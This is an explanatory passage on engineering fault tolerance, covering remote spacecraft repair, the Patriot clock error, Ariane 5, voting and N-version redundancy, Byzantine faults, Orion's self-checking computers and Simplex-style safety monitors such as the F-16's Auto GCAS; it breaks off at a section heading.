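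The other opening was a command that the hardware processes without the software. It sets a few bits that the software reads at startup, which make it start without using the flash memory. The team sent this command repeatedly on the morning of the 21st day. Spirit then created an empty file system in working memory, with a tenth of the space, and started normally. The bits were lost whenever the power went off, so the engineers had to resend the command every morning while they looked for the cause. They deleted files left over from the flight to Mars, later erased all of the flash memory, and resumed science on the 33rd day.

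### What a remote repair needs

Both repairs depended on a small part of the spacecraft that the fault had not affected. Engineers need some working circuit or code, usually a small program called a loader, that can accept a command and change what the computer runs. Voyager 1 still accepted commands because the dead chip was in the computer that packages data. Spirit's file error disabled much of its software, but the bypass command went through hardware. If either fault had blocked commands, engineers on Earth could not have repaired it, even if they understood it.

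The repaired code also has to fit in available memory. Voyager 1 had just enough free space, scattered across its memory, and Spirit could use its working memory in place of flash.

A lack of telemetry slowed both teams. The Voyager team waited three and a half months for a memory readout that let them locate the damage. Spirit's software recorded how much memory was free, but the usual analysis tools did not read the format, and only a few people on the software team knew the record existed. For two days, the Spirit team's best evidence was the timing of the rover's radio signals. The rover's fault responses changed the timing and data rate of its transmissions, so even a transmission without usable data narrowed down the possible causes.

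Engineers can try a repair before sending it if they have a copy of the machine on the ground. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1993) credits spare hardware, on which engineers could test workarounds, with saving Voyager 2 from two faults that could have ended its mission. Voyager 1 was repaired without such a copy, but a single success is little evidence of how often that would work. A copy can also mislead engineers if its state differs from the real machine's. Spirit's test computers had held fewer files than the rover did when it began work on Mars, so they never ran out of memory as the rover did. One rehearsal showed free memory shrinking, but nobody analysed that data until after the fault.

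Finally, remote repair requires time. Voyager 1 had no approaching deadline, but Spirit would have lost its power supply if separate hardware had not disconnected the batteries before they ran flat. Sunlight restarted the rover the next morning, giving the engineers another day to work on the repair.

### Restarting and reverting without help

Machines can make simple repairs of this kind themselves. The simplest is a restart by a watchdog timer, which needs no diagnosis. Restarting clears working memory, so it removes errors that exist only there, such as a flipped bit or a program stuck in a loop. It does not help if the error is in stored code or data, because the computer loads the same error again.

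A second copy of the software, or dual image, covers some of those cases. If one copy will not start, the loader tries the other. Having two copies also makes updates safer, because engineers overwrite only the idle copy, which the machine then starts on trial. If the new version crashes or does not pass its checks in time, the loader rolls the whole program back to the old version.

Spirit had alternating copies of its software and a monitor that forced resets. These safeguards worked as designed but did not help, because each copy read the same flash memory and built the same oversized map. A rollback replaces the program but does not undo changes to the data it reads.

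In April 2004 engineers sent both Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, a new version of their software that automated much of what the engineers had done by hand. After several resets, the software would automatically start without the flash memory. If a shutdown stalled, a hardware alarm clock would cut the power. The software also removed the entries for deleted files before building its map.

The engineers did not set a fixed limit on the map's memory, which Reeves and Neilson consider the correct solution. The change was easy, but it might have exposed other untested behaviour, and proper testing would have taken up a large part of the rovers' expected lifetime. The engineers relied instead on the other changes and on monitoring the free memory from Earth.

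### Dhahran: the correction that arrived a day late

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The Army had already written software that would have corrected the fault.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the report of the US Congress's audit office, explains what went wrong. When a Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where the missile should appear next and searches only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the time since the last detection. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011...), and the computer cut it off after 24 bits. University of Toronto's *Two disasters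 caused by computer arithmetic errors* works out the effect. The cut made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds, and 100 hours contain 3.6 million tenths:

0.000000095 × 3,600,000 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
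| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target fell outside the range gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (Skeel, 1992) explains why the Patriot's clock error mattered. The computer needed only the difference between two clock readings, so if both were wrong in the same proportion, the errors would almost cancel, however long the clock had run. However, when programmers adapted the Patriot to track fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate time conversion but did not use it everywhere it was needed. The computer then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the incomplete repair made a previously harmless rounding error dangerous.

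The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February it received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous operation. The Patriot loses its target at a shift of 50 per cent, and the shift grows in proportion to running time, so the limit was

8 hours × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours.

GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to work this out. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not say how long "very long" was. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February.

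The repair took 15 days, too long for a fault that became critical after 20 hours. A restart took only 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have kept the shift to about 55 metres and taken the battery out of action for at most 0.3 per cent of the time. The crew needed a specific time limit in the warning more than it needed new software. Even a correct clock would not have guaranteed a hit, because there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, as Skeel notes.

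Ding's *Machine Failing* uses Dhahran to challenge Perrow's view of such accidents. The Patriot was complex and tightly coupled, but specialists understood this fault and had a remedy. In Ding's account, they gave it low priority because they did not believe crews would run the system for so long without a restart. The designers had expected a Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place, but batteries in the Gulf stayed put to guard fixed sites. Ding blames a development process that gave the software's developers too little contact with its users.

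GAO's dates fit this explanation, but Army officials also gave a more ordinary one. Programmers needed five days to produce the correction, and delivery took ten because, the officials said, transport was difficult to arrange in wartime. The mistaken assumption about running times explains the vague warning better than it explains the slow delivery. The Army also had little telemetry of its own. The Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders declined to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did attach them, which is how the Army learned of the shift.

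Ding contrasts the Patriot case with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, when the US Air Force's planning software began to falter as flights increased. Its developers made several fixes within 12 hours, trying each one on a separate copy first and staying in touch with users throughout. The comparison is loose, because a Patriot crew had to shut the battery down for one to two hours to install each new version. Ding also acknowledges that Kabul was a single mission.

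### When an opponent can use the repair channel

The Dhahran fault did its damage even though no enemy knew about it. An enemy who did know could have fired at the batteries that had been running longest, and one able to send new software to a Patriot could have made it fail without relying on an existing fault.

Remote repair lets someone far away replace a machine's program, so the machine has to verify who that person is. Usually, the manufacturer signs each update with a secret key, and the machine checks this digital signature with a matching public key before installing anything. But the software that performs such checks can have flaws. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from the company Anthropic, found one in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents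 that confirm a website's identity, and so run a fake site for a bank. A machine that used the same check to recognise its update server, and did not separately verify the update's signature, could have accepted software from an impostor. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

Some features that help with accidental faults become weaknesses under attack. An attacker may use rollback to reinstall an old version with a known vulnerability. Designers can block the machine from installing versions below a certain number, but then it may have nothing to return to if the new version fails. A command like Spirit's is useful because it takes effect without the main software, which would also make it dangerous if an attacker could send it.

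Patches also need to be installed quickly, because releasing a fix can reveal the flaw. Attackers can compare the old and new versions, find what changed, and exploit the flaw on every machine that still runs the old one. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. To give defenders a head start, people who find a flaw normally report it privately and withhold the details, usually for 90 days or until a patch is available.

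AI has made finding flaws much faster than fixing them. Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse, and publishes a running count. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to developers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
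| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Remainder | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the backlog tripled. Over these 164 days Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, while developers patched about three. Some of the gap was unavoidable, since developers had had little time to deal with the newest reports.

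VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes, with only 15 added since early September. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the counts differ because Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while the figure of 629 includes every flaw for which developers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is more relevant here, because a patch works even if the developers never replied. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws.

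Some reports describe no real danger. Outside firms judged 94.2 per cent of the findings they checked to be valid, but they checked only about 17 per cent of Anthropic's 37,966 findings. The lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, assessed 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Mistaken reports mean that the true backlog is smaller than the number of reports, but they also take time that developers need for the genuine ones.

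Attackers have not yet made much use of these discoveries. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding 442 catalogued flaws, and knows of two that attackers have exploited. That rate is low, but it is a poor guide to the risk from the thousands of flaws whose details are still private, since attackers with similar tools could find those themselves.

These counts all stop when a project's developers release a patch. The maker of a car or drone that uses the software still has to adopt the patch, test it with the rest of the machine, deliver it, and find a time when the machine can stop for installation. At Dhahran, delivery alone took twice as long as writing the fix.

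## Redundant computers and voting

A machine in the middle of a landing or a motorway bend has no time for a repair or even a restart. It can run several computers at once so that a correct output is already available when one of them fails, which engineers call masking the fault.

Masking suits time-critical systems because they can keep producing correct output without first diagnosing the fault. In the classic arrangement, triple modular redundancy, three identical computers perform the same calculation on the same inputs, and a voter passes on any result that at least two of them share. If one computer produces a wrong steering command, the voter still delivers the right one in the same cycle. Finding out which part broke, and why, can wait, provided someone does it before a second computer fails.

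### Two out of three

Suppose each computer survives the mission with probability *r*, the computers fail independently, and the voter never fails. The system works if all three computers work, which has probability r³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3r²(1 − r). The total is

R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³.

| Reliability of one computer, r | Failure probability, one computer | Failure probability, three with a vote |
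|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.028 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.78 |

Voting makes a system of good computers much more reliable. But when r is below 0.5, the majority is more likely to be broken than working, so a single computer would be more reliable.

If a computer fails at a constant rate λ, its reliability after time *t* is e^(−λt). This falls to 0.5 after about 69 per cent of its average lifetime, and from then on three computers with a vote are less reliable than one. Three computers with a vote last 5/(6λ) on average, compared with 1/λ for one computer alone. Voting is therefore better suited to six minutes of descent than to an unattended probe that must last for decades. An unpowered spare that takes over when the first computer fails suits the probe better, because the two lifetimes roughly add up.

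Hogan (2009) warns in *Effective Fault Management Guidelines*, written for builders of military satellites, that a fault in the voting circuit, or in a connector that two of the three channels share, can defeat the whole arrangement with no spare to switch to. If the voter itself fails with probability 0.001, the total failure probability for r = 0.99 rises from 0.0003 to 0.0013, and the voter accounts for most of it.

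Masking can also hide faults that engineers need to find. A satellite could launch with one of its three computers already dead, and its outputs would look normal. It would then need both remaining computers to work, and the chance that at least one fails is about 0.02, twice that of a single computer. Hogan therefore recommends test points that let engineers check each channel separately before launch. He also recommends a way to correct bits flipped by radiation. The voter can tolerate one flipped bit, but uncorrected ones accumulate in different channels until two channels are wrong at the same time.

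Sensor readings need a different kind of vote, because two healthy sensors rarely give exactly the same number. The usual solution is to take the middle value. If three altimeters read 101, 103 and 560 metres, the result is 103. A single bad sensor can never move the result outside the range of the two good ones.

### Failures that the computers share

The formula depends on the computers failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one cause, such as a power surge, overheating or a software bug, disables several of them together. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each unit's failures strikes all the units at once, while the rest strike independently. If *q* is a unit's failure probability, and is small, then three units with a vote fail with a probability of about

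βq + 3[(1 − β)q]².

For q = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this gives 0.0005 + 0.00027, or about 0.0008. Although only one failure in 20 is shared, shared failures account for about two-thirds of the risk. Adding two more computers and taking a majority of five would reduce the total only to about 0.0005, because extra computers don't protect against a cause that disables them all. Halving β achieves almost the same improvement without extra hardware.

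β is hard to know in advance. Hogan concludes from past anomalies that most failures of space vehicles have a common cause, usually an error in specification, design or implementation. He advises against calculating a mission's chance of success because the probabilities of most of these causes are not well known. An attacker can also cause a shared failure deliberately, which β does not account for because it describes failures that happen by chance.

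### Ariane 5

β was effectively 1 for the fault that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket measured its orientation and speed with two inertial reference units that had identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it, ready to take over as soon as the main computer detected a failure.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss of the rocket to a number conversion that failed in both the backup and active units. About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, each unit tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, but the number exceeded the maximum of 32,767. The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any such error, so the backup stopped, and the active unit stopped one 72-millisecond data cycle later.

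The main computer now had no unit to switch to. The active unit had sent diagnostic data as it stopped, and the main computer treated that data as flight measurements, so it swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel and began to break up about two seconds after the units stopped.

The calculation served no purpose in flight. It belonged to a routine that aligns the unit before lift-off, and it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off because of a requirement from Ariane 4. On that rocket, the feature let the launch team resume a countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. The team had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature.

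The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep those values small. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and nobody had tested the units on the ground with the new trajectory. The Board says such a test would have exposed the fault.

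Stopping the processor would have been a sensible response to a random hardware fault, since the other unit would probably have been healthy. The Board criticises this bias towards random failures. Both units were healthy, but the response to the error turned them off. The Board suggests that they could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. It also says that engineers should treat software as faulty until the best available methods show that it is correct, which reverses the assumption behind the design.

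### Independently written software

Ten identical units would have stopped just as the two did, because all ten would have run the same program. The obvious remedy is to give each computer a different program. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from the same specification, and a voter compares their results. A bug in one version does no harm as long as the others handle the same case correctly.

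Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. To enter the experiment, each version had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

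Six of the 27 versions never failed, and the worst got 99 per cent of the cases right. But two or more versions failed together in 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened in about 127 cases. In two cases, eight versions failed at once.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give wrong answers in borderline cases because the computer rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Programs from one university shared failures with programs from the other, so a common teacher does not explain them. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at JPL, also wrote a version with several shared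 faults.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment measured a casual classroom process, with too little testing and too few rules for keeping the programmers apart. They had since run their own experiment with six programs and stricter methods, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

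In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson argue that the number of identical faults is the wrong measure. A voter compares outputs, and different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA group had not published the failure rates needed to test whether programs fail independently. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had published such rates for 20 programs written with methods similar to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence.

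Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on the narrow question, because their critics conjectured about better methods but did not test the conjecture statistically. But Knight and Leveson's data also show that voting helped.

| Experiment | Average failure rate, one version | Average failure rate, three versions with a vote | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson, 27 versions | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | about 18 times |
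| NASA-led study, 20 versions | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |

If the 27 versions had failed independently, the three-version failure rate would have been about 0.000001, roughly 40 times lower than the actual rate. In the beta-factor model, this result corresponds to a β of roughly 5 or 6 per cent. That figure comes from one small problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, so it does not carry over to the software of a car or a spacecraft. Knight and Leveson say that the result may not extend to other programs. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical test can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

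The dispute was also about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system fails only if it delivers a wrong answer, so three versions that all disagree have not failed. Knight and Leveson reply that, by that definition, a program that always stopped would be perfectly reliable. Whether giving no answer is acceptable depends on the machine. The Swedish railways ran two different programs for signals around Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the two disagreed. Two versions are enough there because a stopped train is safe, but a rocket in flight still needs an answer when its versions disagree.

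N-version programming used to be too expensive for all but a few safety-critical projects. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again, because large language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. These versions may not be independent, since programs from one model, or from several models trained on much the same code, could well share misconceptions as the students did. The only way to find out is to run the versions on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

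### When healthy computers disagree

Voting also requires the healthy computers to start from the same inputs. A Byzantine fault, in which a component sends different information to different observers, can make healthy computers disagree. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan by messenger when some of them are traitors. In a solution, all healthy receivers must settle on the same value, and if the sender is healthy, that value must be the one it sent.

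Three units cannot meet these conditions if one may be faulty. Suppose unit A sends an order, "brake" or "coast", to computers B and C, which then send each other the order they received.

| Faulty unit | What A sends to B | What C reports to B | What B must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, which misreports A's order | brake | coast | brake, because A is healthy |
| A, which sent "coast" to C | brake | coast | the same as C |

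B receives the same messages in both cases, so it has to brake in both. By the same reasoning, C has to obey the "coast" it received from A. If A is faulty, both healthy computers follow their rule correctly, but one brakes while the other coasts. Better programming cannot help, because neither computer can tell from its messages which case it is in.

A fourth unit solves the problem. A sends its order to B, C and D. Each of them passes what it received to the other two, then takes the majority of its three values. If D is faulty, B still has two correct copies, which outvote the third. If A is faulty, then B, C and D are all healthy and end up with the same three values, so they agree, though possibly on a bad order. If no value has a majority, they use a fixed default.

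In general, tolerating *f* Byzantine faults requires at least 3f + 1 units. To prove this, Lamport and colleagues suppose that 3f units are enough. Three computers could then each simulate *f* of those units and so solve the three-unit problem, which has no solution. The bound holds for ordinary messages, which a faulty unit can misreport. If each message carries a signature that no other unit can forge, C cannot misrepresent A's order, and the problem can be solved with any number of units.

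The extra units also have to exchange more messages. With Lamport and colleagues' method, four units need 9 messages to agree on one value even if one unit is faulty, and seven units need 156 to agree even if two are faulty. The exchange takes time that a fast control loop may not have. Loveless, Dreslinski and colleagues note in *IGOR* that existing systems of this kind have to agree on the sensor data before each calculation, and that the delay makes the vehicle's control less accurate.

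Byzantine faults have ordinary physical causes. NASA's *System Agreement Failures* describes one that occurred on 13 May 2008, while a space shuttle was taking on propellant for its next mission. One of its four main computers disagreed with the other three. Three seconds later a second one stopped agreeing, and by the time engineers were looking for the cause, all four disagreed with one another. The computers were all healthy, but a diode had cracked in a unit that passed data to them, which shortened some of the electrical pulses. The least sensitive receiver missed these pulses first, and the others began to miss them as the crack widened. Four computers were enough to tolerate the fault, but the software that managed them did not handle it correctly.

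The same source reports similar trouble in a data network developed for cars with electronic steering and braking. Researchers bombarded one of its chips with heavy ions, which made it send messages slightly too early or too late. Chips with fast clocks accepted an early message, but chips with slow clocks rejected it. The network then split into two groups that stopped communicating with each other, and in several runs the whole system failed. Later versions of the chip have better protection.

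According to Hogan, space vehicles rarely use the full protection of the 3f + 1 approach, because the additional units are heavy and normal variation between sensors can look like a fault.

### Computers that fall silent

The three-unit problem arises because a faulty computer keeps sending data. If a computer always stopped sending data when it failed, the others could ignore it, and *f* + 1 computers would be enough to survive *f* failures. NASA's Orion capsule, which carried astronauts around the Moon on the Artemis II mission in 2026, comes close to this arrangement.

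NASA's *Avionics and Software* describes four self-checking flight computer modules. Kugler (2026) explains in *Artemis II’s Fault-Tolerant Computer* that each module contains two processors running the same software. If their results differ, the module stops all output without having to determine which processor was wrong. The spacecraft takes its commands from the first module on a priority list that is still transmitting, so no majority is necessary. The silent module resets itself, gets the spacecraft's current position and condition from the others, and rejoins them within 22 seconds.

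Orion has eight processors, one more than a majority vote would need to survive three simultaneous faults, so this design does not save hardware. It is simpler, though, because comparing two results is easier than finding a majority among many, and a module that has gone silent cannot send false data to the others. Ariane 5's inertial unit, by contrast, kept sending data after it had stopped measuring.

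The weak point is the time a module spends resetting. A Learning Day's *Artemis II fault tolerance* (2026), quoting the same article, says that Orion can lose three modules within 22 seconds and fly on with the last. A fourth loss in that time would leave none. *Review of Artemis I Mission Radiation Challenges and Data* (Bailey, Gaza and colleagues, 2023) reports that cosmic rays caused two module upsets during the 25-day uncrewed test flight of 2022. Engineers had predicted 0.37 upsets per module in 21 days, or about 1.8 for four modules over the whole flight. Recovery took 29 seconds rather than the predicted 20.

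At the predicted rate, the chance that one of the other three modules has an upset during those 29 seconds is

3 × 0.37 × 29 ÷ (21 × 86,400) ≈ 0.000018,

or about 1 in 56,000. It is higher in the radiation belts around Earth and during solar storms. An analysis of these upset rates led the designers to add another computer.

In *Modeling of Radiation Effects on Spacecraft Hardware*, Reistle and Hamlin (2026) simulate redundant systems that suffer both brief upsets and permanent breakdowns, and find that the main risk is usually a breakdown followed by an upset. Their numbers are only illustrative, but Orion's upset rate shows why this happens. If a craft had just two such modules and one broke permanently halfway through a 21-day mission, the other would have about a 17 per cent chance of an upset in the remaining ten and a half days. Any upset would leave the craft without a computer until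 the module had reset.

Like voting, self-checking misses a bug that every processor shares. Orion therefore carries a backup computer with different hardware, a different operating system and simpler software that another team developed. NASA says the backup can complete a re-entry or an engine burn by itself.

### Protecting only the vulnerable parts

Delivery drones and family cars have less budget, space and power for redundant computers than a crewed spacecraft, where eight processors and a backup can be justified. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, propose duplicating only the parts of the software that faults easily disrupt.

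Researchers flipped bits in the processors running Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars, and recorded how often the error changed the car's final commands. The early stages, which process camera and laser data and locate the car on a map, were fairly robust because they handle so much overlapping data that one wrong number often has no effect. The late stages, which plan the path and issue the commands, were fragile. In three of them, 20, 71 and 80 per cent of errors changed the final commands. But each of these three runs in less than a tenth of a millisecond, so running them twice adds little computing time.

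Wan and colleagues therefore protect the early stages with a software check that repeats the calculation if the output jumps suddenly. They run the late stages on two processors and save the incoming messages so that a stage can restart if the processors' outputs differ.

| Protection in the car | Computing delay (ms) | Distance needed to avoid an object (m) | Extra energy for computing | Errors that reach the output |
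|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 164 | 5.00 | – | 46.5% |
| Check for sudden jumps everywhere | 245 | 5.47 | 33% | 24.2% |
| Run everything twice on one computer | 347 | 6.05 | 75% | 11.7% |
| Three computers with a vote | 164 | 5.00 | 170% | 0% |
| Duplicate computers with saved states | 610 | 7.56 | 92% | 0% |
| Selective protection | 173 | 5.05 | 4% | 0% |

Rollback to a saved state stopped every error, but it added 446 ms to each response. The test car drove at 5.6 metres per second, so it travelled about 2.5 metres during the delay. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), it would travel more than 13 metres. Voting added no delay, but the three computers used so much power that they cut the electric car's driving time per charge from 7.7 hours to 5.6. With selective protection, the car could drive for almost 7.7 hours.

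Wan and colleagues found similar results for a simulated drone. When they injected faults, 12.2 per cent of missions failed without protection and none failed with selective protection, which increased the computing delay from 871 to 897 ms and reduced endurance by 0.7 per cent. Using three computers with a vote was just as effective and reduced endurance by only 3.8 per cent, because flying takes far more energy than computing. Full triplication is therefore a more reasonable choice than the car's figures suggest, provided the drone can carry the weight and its owner can afford the hardware.

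A result of 0 per cent means that none of the injected faults got through, but Wan and colleagues injected only brief bit flips inside a processor. They assumed that error-correcting codes already protected the memory. Their method would also miss a bug in the planning software, because both processors run the same software.

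## Monitors that hand control to a simpler backup

Designers can guard against bugs in the main software by adding a much simpler backup, such as one that only brakes to a stop, and a monitor that determines whether the main software or the backup controls the machine.

### The Simplex design

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026) credits it to a 2001 paper by Sha. The main controller performs well, but nobody has verified that it is always safe. It may be a neural network, a complicated planner or a human pilot. The backup controller is simple enough to verify. The monitor passes on the main controller's commands until the machine is about to reach a state from which the backup could not save it, and then switches to the backup. Engineers first used the design to test new controllers on safety-critical machines, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture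 to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025).

Voting needs several units that can all do the same job. In a Simplex system, the backup has a smaller job because it only has to maintain or restore safety, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. A car's main controller has to handle junctions, cyclists and roadworks, while its backup might only brake in lane.

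*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses "run time assurance" for the wider family of methods that check and correct a controller's commands during operation. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as extremely improbable only if it occurs less than about once in a billion flight hours, and engineers can rarely show reliability close to that for a neural network. With run time assurance, they can concentrate the proof on the monitor and the backup, and they don't have to repeat it whenever they change the main controller.

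### When to switch

A machine can be within all its safety limits and still be certain to break one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time. The monitor therefore needs a stricter test than whether the machine is within its limits now. It uses the safe set, which contains only the states from which the backup can keep the machine within its limits from then on. The switching rule is:

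*Obey the main controller only if, in the worst case, the machine will still be in the safe set at the next check. Otherwise, obey the backup.*

If the machine starts in the safe set, the monitor keeps it there. The monitor accepts the main controller's command only if the machine will still be in the set at the next check. Otherwise, the backup takes over from a state that it can handle by definition. The machine is in the safe set at the next check either way, and the same reasoning then applies again. None of this depends on how the main controller behaves, so it holds even if that controller is a badly trained network or an unconscious pilot.

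For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the safe set follows from the stopping distance. If the car travels at speed *v*, brakes at a rate *a*, and takes a time *t* to start braking, it needs

d = vt + v²/(2a).

A vehicle moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay travels 6 metres during the delay and 33 metres while braking, or 39 metres in total. The monitor must act before the obstacle is any closer than that. The delay has to include both the wait until the monitor's next check and the time the brakes take to respond.

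| Assumption | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Distance at which the monitor must act (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast monitor | 0.3 | 6 | 39 |
| Slow monitor | 1.0 | 6 | 53 |
| Fast monitor, car may accelerate at 3 m/s² during the delay | 0.3 | 6 | 43 |
| Fast monitor, wet road | 0.3 | 4 | 56 |

A monitor that allows for more delay or worse conditions has to act earlier, which leads to needless interventions. Suppose the main controller normally starts braking 45 metres from an obstacle and stops 2 metres short of it, but on one approach in 10,000 it fails to brake. A monitor set to brake hard at 39 metres would intervene only on that approach, while one set to 53 metres would brake hard on all 10,000 to prevent the same crash, risking a collision from behind each time.

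Engineers can calculate the safe set for this car in advance, but not for an aircraft flying over mountains, because that calculation involves too many variables. The monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre during operation. It accepts the main controller's command if the simulated recovery stays within the limits and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still for a car or circling for an aeroplane. Hobbs and colleagues note that the backup then doesn't have to be verified. If the backup's latest plan fails the check, the machine can follow the last plan that passed.

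### The last possible pull-up

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped more than 2,700 metres in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 900 metres above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use the system as an example of runtime assurance in which the main controller is a person.

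Auto GCAS on the F-16 has a single recovery manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the manoeuvre started immediately, and compares this path with a digital terrain map plus a safety buffer. The pilot keeps control until the predicted path no longer clears the buffer. The system then starts the manoeuvre, and returns control as soon as the aircraft is going to clear the ground. Engineers could verify this one manoeuvre in advance, and pilots accepted it readily because they had learned to recover the same way.

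The designers' three priorities, in order, were to do no harm, to not interfere, and to prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off if it interferes, and would then lose its protection altogether. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably be enough to make pilots switch it off.

The designers therefore needed to know how late a recovery had to start for pilots to accept it. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, researchers count an activation as a nuisance if it comes more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground. At its average rate of descent, the 2016 aircraft lost about 400 metres of height in 1.5 seconds.

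The system also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, and when equipment it depends on has failed. Without this last precaution, a broken navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. Switching off a faulty monitor is reasonable when a conscious pilot is flying, but on a machine without a pilot it would leave the unverified controller in sole control.

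Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. It counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, more recently counted at least 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. These counts are good evidence that the system works in real emergencies, but they leave out any crashes it failed to prevent, so they can't confirm the 98 per cent estimate. The F-35 fighter has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on two more types of jet, as Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports.

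### Switching back without oscillating

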